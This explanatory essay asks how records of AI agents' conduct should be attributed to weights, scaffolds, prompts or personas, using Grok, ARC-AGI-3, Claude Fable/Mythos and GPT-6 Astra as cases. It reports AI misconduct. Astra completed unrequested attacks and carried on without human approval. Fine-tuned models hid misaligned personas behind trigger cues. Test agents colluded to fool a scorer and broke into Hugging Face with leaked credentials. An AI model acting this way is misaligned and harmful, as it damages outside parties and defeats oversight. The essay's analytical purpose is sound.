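Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested similar prompt changes on several models. They asked general questions under a neutral system prompt and again under a biased one, converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and tested whether the two averages differed by more than chance would explain. One set of biased prompts told the model to believe a conspiracy theory and not to mention that belief. The test detected 62 of 62 such changes in GPT-4o, 62 of 62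 in GPT-4o mini and 61 of 62 in Claude Sonnet 4. It raised at most one false alarm per model in 38 comparisons where the prompt stayed the same. They then gave Grok 4's published prompt a conservative Christian slant, and the test classified all 50 comparisons correctly, 37 with the slant and 13 without. All 37 used the same altered prompt, so the result is strong evidence that the test can detect that edit but weak evidence that it can detect others.

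These results count against the idea that only Grok's answers depend on its system prompt. But the test can't show which model's answers change most, because it detects only whether they changed. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that even a typo in a prompt can trigger a positive result.

That requires counting harmful replies to identical inputs. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested five small models that anyone can download on 300 prompts, each in seven wordings. In the baseline wording, Mistral 7B complied harmfully 91 per cent of the time, Gemma 2 9B 12 per cent, and two Llama models at most 3.33 per cent. The effect of rewording varied by model. One rewording cut Gemma's rate to 0.33 per cent and raised Mistral's to 98.67 per cent, while no rewording significantly changed either Llama model's rate.

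The experiment varied the user's message, not the system prompt, and the models it tested are far smaller than Grok. Still, it supports Bicking's premise that some weights resist the same pressure at least 27 times better than others. No one has proven whether Grok 3, the model on X that July, was among the less resistant ones.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) held the same conversations with several companies' systems while varying the simulated user's political identity. Conversations about abortion later included a question about gun control, and only Grok's answers on guns mirrored the side the user had taken on abortion. This resembles the readiness to go along with users that Musk complained of, but the result comes from Grok 4.3, queried in July 2026, and the audit doesn't establish whether training or instructions caused the mirroring. It also reports that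 Grok 3 is no longer available to query, so outsiders can't run xAI's three lines on the weights that matter most, though xAI may still be able to.

A prompt can also hide a fault in the weights. Soon after Grok 4's release in July 2025, users found that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis and said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". A business that rented Grok 4 and wrote its own prompt might have had the fault without the patch, so the patched chatbot's clean record would have been little evidence of how the business's own system would behave.

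### A layer that outsiders rarely see

All of these comparisons require the text of the prompt. When xAI first published Grok's prompts in May 2025, it and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies to do so, according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a copy of a report in The Verge. DiResta welcomed the idea of public prompts with a version history, but warned in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that xAI's offer might turn out to be "transparency theater".

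Some of that worry proved justified in July. The three lines that xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompts, so when Willison checked GitHub during the incident, he examined the wrong text and first guessed that the "politically incorrect" line was the cause. He has since urged xAI to publish each prompt automatically when it goes live, because the company was copying them over by hand. The May edit never became public, so Kröger and Barkett had to write their own biased prompt for Grok.

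An outsider who cannot see the instructions can still notice that answers have shifted, but cannot tell from the shift alone whether the instructions or the weights changed. A complaint about @grok therefore needs a date, as does a complaint about any version string. It also needs to name the product, because the reports in July concerned only the public bot.

For most other chatbots, outsiders depend on leaks to see the instructions. *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection that was still growing in 2026, includes those for GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2. A leaked prompt may be incomplete, and it doesn't show when the company last changed the instructions.

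## When scaffold and safeguards differ: GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. It tested the same model both times but changed the harness around it. That month Anthropic also released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ in their safeguards. In both cases, a track record attached to the weights alone would mix results that depend partly on other software.

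### Two harnesses for Astra

The benchmark consists of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that a player has to explore, infer the goal and plan its actions. The score combines how many levels a player completes with how few actions it needs compared with people new to the game, so a low score can mean that a player used many actions or that it failed to complete levels. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

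ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to keep for later turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses the features that each model's developer built for long conversations. For Astra, it preserves private reasoning between requests and, when the conversation grows long, condenses older material, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

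ARC Prize treats Standard scores as comparable across models because no model gets help from its developer's memory features. If a model loses information it should have written down, that counts against it. The foundation also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

OpenAI had criticised this approach in July, when the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, which ChatGPT retains, so it argued that the harness tested them under conditions its customers rarely encounter. When reasoning was retained and compaction was on, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games.

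ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

The two headline scores for Astra also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7 per cent came from maximum effort and the 99.9 per cent from high effort, one of the steps below it. ARC Prize's full results allow a fairer comparison:

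| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

In an analysis of variance on these twelve scores, the harness accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation and the effort setting for 8 per cent. The other 7 per cent is interaction, meaning that the effect of effort depends on the harness. The best and worst effort settings are 45 points apart in the Standard harness but 3 points apart in the Provider Adapter, partly because scores can't go above 100. A harder benchmark might reveal larger differences. The interaction figure also includes chance variation, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. For the same reason, Astra's higher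 score with no reasoning than with low reasoning is weak evidence of a real difference.

The Provider Adapter run scored better and, at high effort, cost $18,817, compared with $40,705 for the Standard run. A model wastes a lot of computation when it has to work out the same game again at every turn.

### Changing the model or changing the harness

Claude Opus 5 held the record on ARC-AGI-3 before Astra. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16 per cent, with testing limited to high effort because time was short. The July announcement doesn't name a harness, since the foundation only introduced the two labels in September. But the score almost certainly came from the standard set-up, because The Decoder reported that month that official scores used no provider-specific settings.

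At high effort in the Standard harness, Astra scored 54.8 per cent, about 25 points more than Opus 5. Switching Astra to the Provider Adapter added another 45 points. On this benchmark, changing the harness made more difference than replacing one company's leading model with another's.

The 25-point gap is in some doubt. In July people disputed whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered Claude. If it had, and if it still used that interface for Astra in September, then Opus 5 had an advantage even though both models ran in the same harness, and the gap would be wider on equal terms.

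Measuring the effects of model and scaffold properly would require running every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. The published ARC-AGI-3 results cover only some of those combinations. With both models at maximum effort, retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score by 25 points, and a similar change raised Astra's by 36. That suggests the benefit varies by model, but OpenAI tested Sol on the public games and ARC Prize tested Astra on games it keeps private.

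Opus 5 has also done far better in other agent systems. It scored 100 per cent on the 25 public games in NVIDIA's AVO, which has a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it stops making progress. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports almost the same score for Opus 5 in a scaffold that let it search a log of past moves and write small programs, of which it wrote 734.

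These scores deserve more caution than ARC Prize's own, because both developers were promoting their scaffolds and anyone can study the public games while designing one. Taken at face value, they would erase Astra's lead over Opus 5. NVIDIA warns against crediting AVO with the whole rise from 30 to 100, since its test also used a different effort setting and evaluation. NVIDIA's limited trials of Sol in AVO produced no simple ranking, because Sol often reached the same levels sooner but Opus 5 took fewer actions.

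A scaffold that helps on one task may not help on others. The Decoder reported that, in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's designers knew and 0 per cent on one they didn't. NVIDIA says that AVO is more general because it first developed the system to optimise chip software. That is some evidence of breadth, although NVIDIA took parts of its game interface from another ARC-AGI-3 project.

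These results concern skill, but a scaffold can also cause misconduct. Suppose a customer tells Robin at the start of a long chat that she bought her bicycle fourteen months ago. If Robin's scaffold later drops the oldest messages, Robin may promise a refund that it would have denied if it still had the whole conversation. If this were recorded against the weights, the florist would see a warning about a fault in the bicycle shop's scaffold.

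### Scores that lose their labels

News coverage of Astra's score often left out the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many people, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7, about eight times as high. The like-for-like figures support the claim of a large advance, but they don't show that the model alone took the benchmark from near zero to near perfect.

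ARC Prize promises to label every result clearly, but its *Results* summary has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 that doesn't name the harness, so readers can easily compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. GPT-6 appears at 99.95 per cent and Opus 5 at 30.16, an apparent difference of about 70 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 appears at 72.44, and a reader who remembered Astra's 62.7 might conclude that Sonnet was better. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that results may come from either harness, which is a reason for caution but doesn't settle any particular comparison.

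Published scores can also omit the effort setting. TNW describes a Fortune investigation that found OpenAI had changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. Sol's score on a security benchmark rose from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent, and the higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. A customer who relied on that score would have received a different configuration from the one tested, as would someone who downloaded Llama 4 Maverick because of the experimental version's ranking.

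### One model under two names

Anthropic's names have the opposite problem, because two of them refer to the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the September release, calls Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "two configurations" of its latest model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that prevent certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help or harm. Some findings should therefore count for both deployed systems and others for only one.

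Anthropic had already applied findings about one named model to another in June, when it released an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its automated tests found a low level of misaligned behavior, such as deceiving people or cooperating with misuse, in Mythos 5 and about the same level in the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 would behave similarly because it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

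That is a reasonable inference for the many conversations in which no safeguard intervenes. It is less reliable for predicting what the two systems will do in a restricted field. If testers found that Mythos 5.1 was good at a dangerous task in biology, an ordinary Fable customer shouldn't expect help with that task. The finding would still matter to anyone assessing the risk of people bypassing Fable's safeguards, because the ability would remain in the weights.

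A business that searched only for "Fable 5" would also miss misconduct recorded under "Mythos 5". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions after agents in one of its tests targeted real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Fable's safeguards might have stopped such a task at the start. But if the tendency to ignore an assignment's limits comes from the weights, it could also appear in work that no safeguard covers.

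Anthropic itself mislabeled figures in three sections of that pair's *System Card* (2026), and corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" two days after the June release. The error would matter little for a test in which no safeguard could trigger, but a great deal for a biology test, where one could.

Some of Fable's safeguards switch to another model instead of refusing the request. Anthropic revised the June card to describe one that guards against using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models and triggers "fallback" to an Opus model. Zvi, the blogger who followed the Grok episodes, found in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a very broad range of biology questions also triggered fallback, to Opus 4.8. A wrong answer about biology from "Fable 5" could therefore have come from Opus 4.8.

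Fable entries also need dates, because the software around Fable 5 has already changed in a way that Anthropic thought relevant to its conduct. In the same revision, Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models that had an earlier version of the language-model safeguard, explaining that the safeguard was no longer different in nature from Fable's others.

Benchmark listings sometimes add "with fallback" to the name of a Claude model. The phrase probably means that the score includes answers from the substitute model when a safeguard rejects a request, though a reader should check how each tester uses it. Scores can vary considerably depending on how testers count these requests. Suppose a test has 1,000 biology questions, and Fable's safeguards divert 300 of them, regardless of difficulty. If Fable's weights answer 90 per cent correctly and the substitute answers 70 per cent,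 the score with fallback is 84 per cent. If the tester marks every diverted question as a failure, the score is 63 per cent. Without the safeguards, the same weights would score 90 per cent.

The 84 per cent figure is the best guide for a customer who will use Fable with fallback on similar questions. But it is a poor record of the weights, for the same reason that a router's combined error rate is a poor record of either model behind it.

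### Astra's unrequested attacks

AISI's September test examined Astra's conduct. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version completed attacks nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The targets were simulated, and Astra ran without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the safeguards that screen for misuse.

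OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model" at launch. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that OpenAI put contrary findings from independent testers in the system card but left them out of the announcement. In some of those tests, Astra asked for permission, received no human approval and carried on. OpenAI's claim could still be true of ordinary use, where requests differ from those in the tests and the classifiers are on. But the tests are more relevant to someone planning to give Astra security work.

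Switching the classifiers off makes sense if the aim is to learn about the weights. OpenAI says that AISI switched them off in its earlier live-internet runs to measure underlying capability. To compare the model fairly with Sol, AISI would also have to switch off Sol's classifiers and give both models the same tools, equal time, comparable reasoning effort and the same instructions about what was out of bounds. If one model got a vaguer prompt, the prompt would cause some of the difference between them, as it may have with Grok.

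Identical scaffolds would remove many of these doubts, but not all of them. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a scaffold can keep a model from getting far in a task by discarding its reasoning. If AISI's scaffold suited Astra better, Sol might often have become stuck before it had any chance to attack an out-of-scope target, which would make it look well behaved. A rate of misconduct should therefore be calculated only over the runs in which the model got far enough to misbehave.

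Completing an attack also takes skill. If both models attempted an attack in 30 per cent of runs, and Astra nearly always succeeded while Sol succeeded about one time in five, their rates of completed attacks would be close to AISI's figures, even though neither model was more willing. Completed attacks are the right measure for predicting damage, but a record of willingness needs to include failed attempts as well.

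The percentages alone don't show how easily chance could produce the difference, because that depends on the number of runs. If AISI ran each model 48 times, and Astra attacked in 14 runs and Sol in 3, chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in a hundred. If Astra attacked in 7 of 24 runs and Sol in 1 of 16, the rounded rates would be the same, but chance would produce such a difference about one time in nine. Both calculations treat the runs as independent. Repeating one scenario many times would reveal less about general conduct than spreading the same number of runs over different scenarios.

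Astra's rate is more than four times Sol's, and both models came from the same developer and went through the same institute's test. This is good reason to suspect the weights, and better evidence than scores from unrelated tests would be. But it doesn't justify recording 29.2 per cent as Astra's general attack rate. The entry should include the pre-release version, the scenario, the scaffold and the fact that the classifiers were off. A business using the released model with its classifiers on has a different deployed system, which could attack much less often even if its weights were no less prone to attack.

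## When the persona changes or outlasts the weights

Regular customers of the bicycle shop know Robin by its persona and have probably never heard of weights or scaffolds, so a record filed under the persona would be the easiest for them to look up. But it would predict conduct well only if the same persona reliably came with the same kind of conduct. Experiments since 2025 have produced models that present a helpful persona in nearly every test and a malicious one when a certain cue appears. Companies also replace the weights and keep the persona's name, so users have to guess how much of the old conduct has carried over.

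### Two characters in one set of weights

In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. In each example, an assistant answered a programming request with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for, and gave no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model misbehaved far beyond programming: it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it.

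Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, argue that fine-tuning on bad code can't have taught GPT-4o how an evil character talks about medicine or politics. They think the weights already contained what such a character needs and that fine-tuning activated it. They review two findings that support this. Models fine-tuned on bad medical advice changed internally in very similar ways to models fine-tuned on extreme sports, and carefully constructed conversations have brought out the same sort of character without any fine-tuning.

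### Cues that ordinary tests leave out

Developers rarely train a model only on bad examples, so Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. When 20 per cent of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time. With the same weights and questions, but a system prompt telling it to format its answer as a Python string (a piece of text inside a program), it gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time.

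The cue can also be non-technical. In another experiment, the researchers wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After GPT-4o was trained on a mix with 20 per cent fish recipes, none of its answers to a user bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were.

Later training on good examples reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o models that had been trained only on insecure code, using 10,000 helpful conversations. With the Python prompt, 0.41 per cent of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. At that rate, even a tester who knew to use the prompt and asked 100 questions would have about a 66 per cent chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

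Some developers use inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning, they add an instruction that makes the bad behavior seem appropriate, hoping the model won't show it once the instruction is gone. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on GPT-4.1 with 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, each with the same unusual formatting request, mixed with about 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler in 31 per cent of answers when asked in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave the name at most 1 per cent of the time when the system prompt was empty, but restoring the instruction brought the average close to 100 per cent. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often made the models identify as Hitler, so an operator could trigger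 the bad persona while trying to prevent it.

One of the prompts in a related test nearly repeats two of the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's posts in July 2025. It produced especially high rates of misaligned answers in versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, but not in the original GPT-4.1 or in versions trained on secure code. This fits the view that such lines cause serious harm only when the weights already have some weakness, although it doesn't establish that Grok's weights had one.

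These small experiments used deliberately bad data and questions chosen to reveal misalignment, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often commercial models hide a second persona. The researchers are concerned because bad examples can enter real training data by accident or sabotage, though good examples there will also dilute them.

Suppose a model like the one with 20 per cent insecure code is in wide use, and one conversation in 1,000 contains the cue. If the model misbehaves in 22.3 per cent of those conversations and never in others, it misbehaves in about one conversation in 4,500 overall. A software firm whose system prompt always asks for Python strings would see it misbehave in more than one conversation in five. The useful exposure figure for that firm is the number of conversations with the cue, which a general record probably wouldn't include.

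Keeping a separate track record for each persona would make matters worse, because every bad answer would go into the other persona's record and leave the helpful persona's spotless. Customers can't choose which persona answers them, so the misconduct also has to count against the weights that produced both.

### Measuring a persona inside the model

Researchers can also look for a persona in the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes each word. Much of this work comes from Anthropic and its collaborators. Beckmann and Butlin describe how Chen and others prompted a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to suppress it, and compared the activity in the two cases. In simplified form:

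persona vector = average activity when showing the trait − average activity when suppressing it

The result is a direction, and a model's position along it indicates how strongly the trait is present. When researchers push the model's activity further along the "evil" direction, its answers become malicious, and when they push it back, the malice subsides. The direction therefore probably helps cause the behavior.

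Lu and others mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged each model's activity in each role. Although the activity has thousands of dimensions, four accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B. Reaching the same share took eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important dimension, which they call the assistant axis, has teachers and librarians at one end and ghosts and demons at the other. The roles fall in nearly the same order along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

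Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain such findings with the persona selection model. In their account, a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of people because this helps it predict text. Later training makes the helpful assistant much more likely to appear, but leaves the other characters in the weights. Consistent with this, Lu and others found that the assistant axis also steered models towards helpful human types before they had the later training.

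A long conversation can move a model along the axis. In one of Lu and others' tests, the user gradually asked Qwen to focus on its own experience until it claimed to be conscious, and its position drifted steadily away from the assistant end. Keeping its position above a threshold stopped the claims. Beckmann and Butlin then edited only the model's stored activity from its own earlier replies, shifting it by about 15 per cent along the axis. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. On a scale from 0 for the assistant to 9 for the conscious-seeming character, the edit lowered the average score across twelve other questions from 5.5 to 2.1. Beckmann and Butlin describe the experiment, which used one model and one conversation, as preliminary.

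A provider could log these positions and record whether misconduct happened near the assistant end or after a long drift. This is an inference; none of these researchers proposes it. The provider would have to measure the model's activity only during its own replies, because Beckmann and Butlin found that its activity while reading a user's messages seems to reflect the user. The bicycle shop couldn't keep such a log because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

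It is also unclear whether personas have natural boundaries. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence that models settle into distinct regions, at least for the assistant and the evil persona. If models instead shift gradually from one persona to another, a provider could still choose a cut-off, but moving it would change how many incidents were recorded for each persona.

Outward manner is an unreliable substitute for such measurements, because two models could both sign their messages "Voldemort" and still respond differently to harmful requests. According to research that Beckmann and Butlin cite, a helpful assistant playing the character still refuses such requests, while a model that has taken on the character more deeply does not.

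### The same name on new weights

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested that they had lost a familiar companion, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over users' objections.

The product was still called "ChatGPT", but for those users the persona had changed. They could notice a colder tone within a few messages. A change in how often the model gave bad advice would have been much harder to detect, because one user sees too few serious mistakes to estimate a rate. The protests are good evidence that the new model's manner was different, but weak evidence about whether its conduct was better or worse. Some of GPT-4o's appeal may even have come from its flattery.

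Anthropic has kept the name Claude through every generation of its models. It also trains them towards a character and set of values that it describes in a document called Claude's constitution. The name therefore refers partly to the character Anthropic is aiming for. This shared aim gives some reason to expect one Claude model to behave like the next, but training may come closer to it in some models than in others.

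Published comparisons of successive models are mixed on whether one model's record predicts the next one's. On Anthropic's misalignment tests, Opus 4.8's record would have been a good predictor of the newer Mythos 5's, although models with equal totals can have different faults. But a business that relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's record in the UK AI Security Institute's attack tests would have been badly wrong about the damage GPT-6 Astra could do.

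Dubiński and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by fine-tuning GPT-4o and the later GPT-4.1 on the same examples. In one set, users asked for insecure code for teaching. When the test questions also mentioned teaching, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned GPT-4o only 0.3 per cent. Both gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. A clean record for GPT-4o in classrooms would therefore have been poor evidence of how GPT-4.1 would behave there, even with the same fine-tuning.

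The old record still has some value, so a reader can discount it instead of discarding it. Suppose Robin made three false promises in 3,000 conversations before the shop switched to new weights, and three in 300 afterwards. Combining both records gives a rate of 0.18 per cent, while ignoring the old one gives 1 per cent. A reader who counts the old record as only 200 conversations, with 0.2 false promises, gets 3.2 in 500, or 0.64 per cent. The choice of 200 is a judgement. Providers could give readers better evidence for it by running the same tests on each new model and its predecessor, and showing how much the rates usually change.

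### Which interlocutor a record would follow

Philosophers disagree about whether anything survives these changes. Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to a memory thread. He rejects the model in the abstract because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones. He rejects a particular machine because it may handle many conversations at once, while one conversation may pass through machines in several states. The model's run through one conversation, wherever the machines are, comes closer, but the provider may switch models halfway. He therefore chooses the thread, in which each run takes over the conversation so far from the one before.

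Beckmann and Butlin think changing the model breaks the continuity. A model stores intermediate results as it reads and writes. A different model can't use them, so it has to reread the text and compute its own. In their example, Claude writes a line to rhyme with "grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before the line began and guided the words leading up to it. If the provider had switched models after the first two words, the new model would have received those words without the plan and might have ended the line with "habit".

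They prefer to follow one model's run through one conversation, which they call the virtual instance, but they take two views based on personas equally seriously. On the instance-persona view, a new entity begins when the persona changes during a conversation. On the model-persona view, an entity is the machinery in one model that produces one persona, wherever that persona appears. The views differ on whether the user is still dealing with the same entity after three kinds of change:

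| View | New model, same conversation | New persona, same conversation | New conversation, same model and persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread | Same | Same | Different |
| Virtual instance | Different | Same | Different |
| Instance-persona | Different | Different | Different |
| Model-persona | Different | Different | Same |

None of these authors draws conclusions about track records, so the applications here are inferences. If a customer's biology question triggers the fallback from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, a record attached to Chalmers's thread would keep the whole conversation together. That would suit a complaint about a broken promise, because the customer experienced one exchange. A record attached to the virtual instance would start a new entry at the switch, which would be more useful to an engineer looking for the fault. Neither record would help the next customer much, because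 the thread and the virtual instance don't outlast the conversation.

The model-persona view would let a record build up across conversations. It would also keep separate records for the same persona on old and new weights, which the GPT-4.1 result suggests is wise. The main objection to it as a theory of minds is that nothing connects the conversations, because the persona can't remember in one what it said in another. This matters less for predicting general tendencies than for judging promises. Robin may be honest in every conversation and still contradict a promise it made the day before. Beckmann and Butlin add that if training ever removed every persona except the assistant, their model-persona view would come close to treating the whole model as one mind. A record attached to the model-persona would then be almost the same as one attached to the weights.

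Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, are more willing to accept that a character can outlast a model. They use Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, a regularity that lets people predict something far more efficiently than a full physical description would. Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, doesn't qualify, because physics predicts everything the ball does and two castaways would have no reason to agree about its personality. A chatbot's character does qualify, they argue, because the chatbot responds. If two users make the same wrong guess about whether it will refuse a request, both can test the guess and correct it.

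Keeling and Street hold that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, so several models can sustain it in turn, provided enough of its dispositions carry over. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that passes from one man to another. A record keeper could adopt almost the same rule and continue the file for as long as the old entries still predict the new conduct. The keeper would need to compare conduct before and after each change, because a shared name isn't enough evidence that the entries still apply. Keeling and Street's theory also implies that the user helps to produce the character. If so, a record of what Qwen said after long questioning about its experience is partly a record of the questioner, and should include what the user wrote.

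Jonathan Birch, their main opponent, regards the lasting character as an illusion. He compares a chatbot to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor at every visit. However detailed the notes are, the new doctor is still a different person. Keeling and Street reply that the comparison fails when the same model continues the conversation, because the second "doctor" is then a functional duplicate of the first, with the same memories and dispositions. Beckmann and Butlin also think Birch underestimates what passes from one step to the next. When Llama 3 70B processes a token that follows 100 others, it draws on 64,000 separate links to the earlier ones, and the number grows with the length of the text.

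A record keeper can accept Birch's conclusion and still find the file useful. Patients reasonably consult a practice's record even though the doctors change, because the practice hires them and sets the procedures. For Robin, the shop and the provider would have that role. Chalmers speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to avoid assuming that a chatbot has a mind. Predicting a chatbot's conduct doesn't require that assumption either, only that the conduct be regular enough to interpret.

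### How easily a persona can be copied

Keeling and Street's test of a real pattern doesn't require the pattern to be unique. Two unrelated systems could both be predictably cheerful, patient and apologetic. Gemma, Qwen and Llama come from three different companies but have similar assistant axes. This suggests that the helpful assistant is much the same kind of character in all three, so a helpful manner does little to identify any of them.

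A more distinctive persona is also easy to copy. A system prompt can supply a name, a tone and a few catchphrases, and a little fine-tuning can reproduce more than that. The Hitler persona needed only 90 training examples about Hitler. In other work that Beckmann and Butlin review, fine-tuning a model on 600 short questions and answers in which it claimed to be conscious also gave it a desire for autonomy and a dislike of monitoring. Imitators can therefore reproduce some of a persona's apparent values as well as its voice.

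A dishonest shop could therefore paste a few of Robin's published replies into a system prompt and launch a copy under the same name the same day. Customers who trusted Robin's refund promises would recognise the greeting, the jokes and the sign-off, but the new system might run on different weights, have no authority to issue refunds, and belong to a firm they had never dealt with.

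## When many instances act at once: the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents at the time, and most of them ran the same model on the same kind of task. The incident gives some evidence of how alike such instances are, and of whether to record them as 700 offenders or one.

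### How the agents got in

OpenAI and outside investigators published separate accounts on 26 August. OpenAI's is the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

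The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known security flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and meant to keep each one isolated. Some discovered they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the server's main message board.

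Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They soon found another way to generate the right answers, but expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, but the agents looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some hoped to learn how it worked from material on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Over the next three days, hundreds of agents used such credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to enter its internal systems.

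Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was an autonomous agent, but not who was running it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it still didn't know which model was involved. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, when it found Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Identifying the responsible company might have taken much longer if OpenAI hadn't been investigating its own agents.

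Identifying the model took longer still. OpenAI's first announcement named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, but its August report describes the second as a research model that the company never intended to release. Anyone who had filed the incident under OpenAI's next product would have had to correct the entry. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI later said GPT-6 Astra was not involved.

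### How many agents joined

The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI withheld the exact number it launched, but if it was 20,000, 3.5 per cent attacked Hugging Face. Among the 1,200 agents on the message board, the share was about 58 per cent. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them joined.

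The last figure is the best guide to how willing these agents were to attack once they had the chance, because many of the other agents on the board had probably finished before the attack or arrived too late. But it would be a poor estimate for the model in general, because the 533 agents had already spent hours working with others on ways to cheat. If a record gave only the number of attackers, readers couldn't tell whether the fault was rare or nearly universal.

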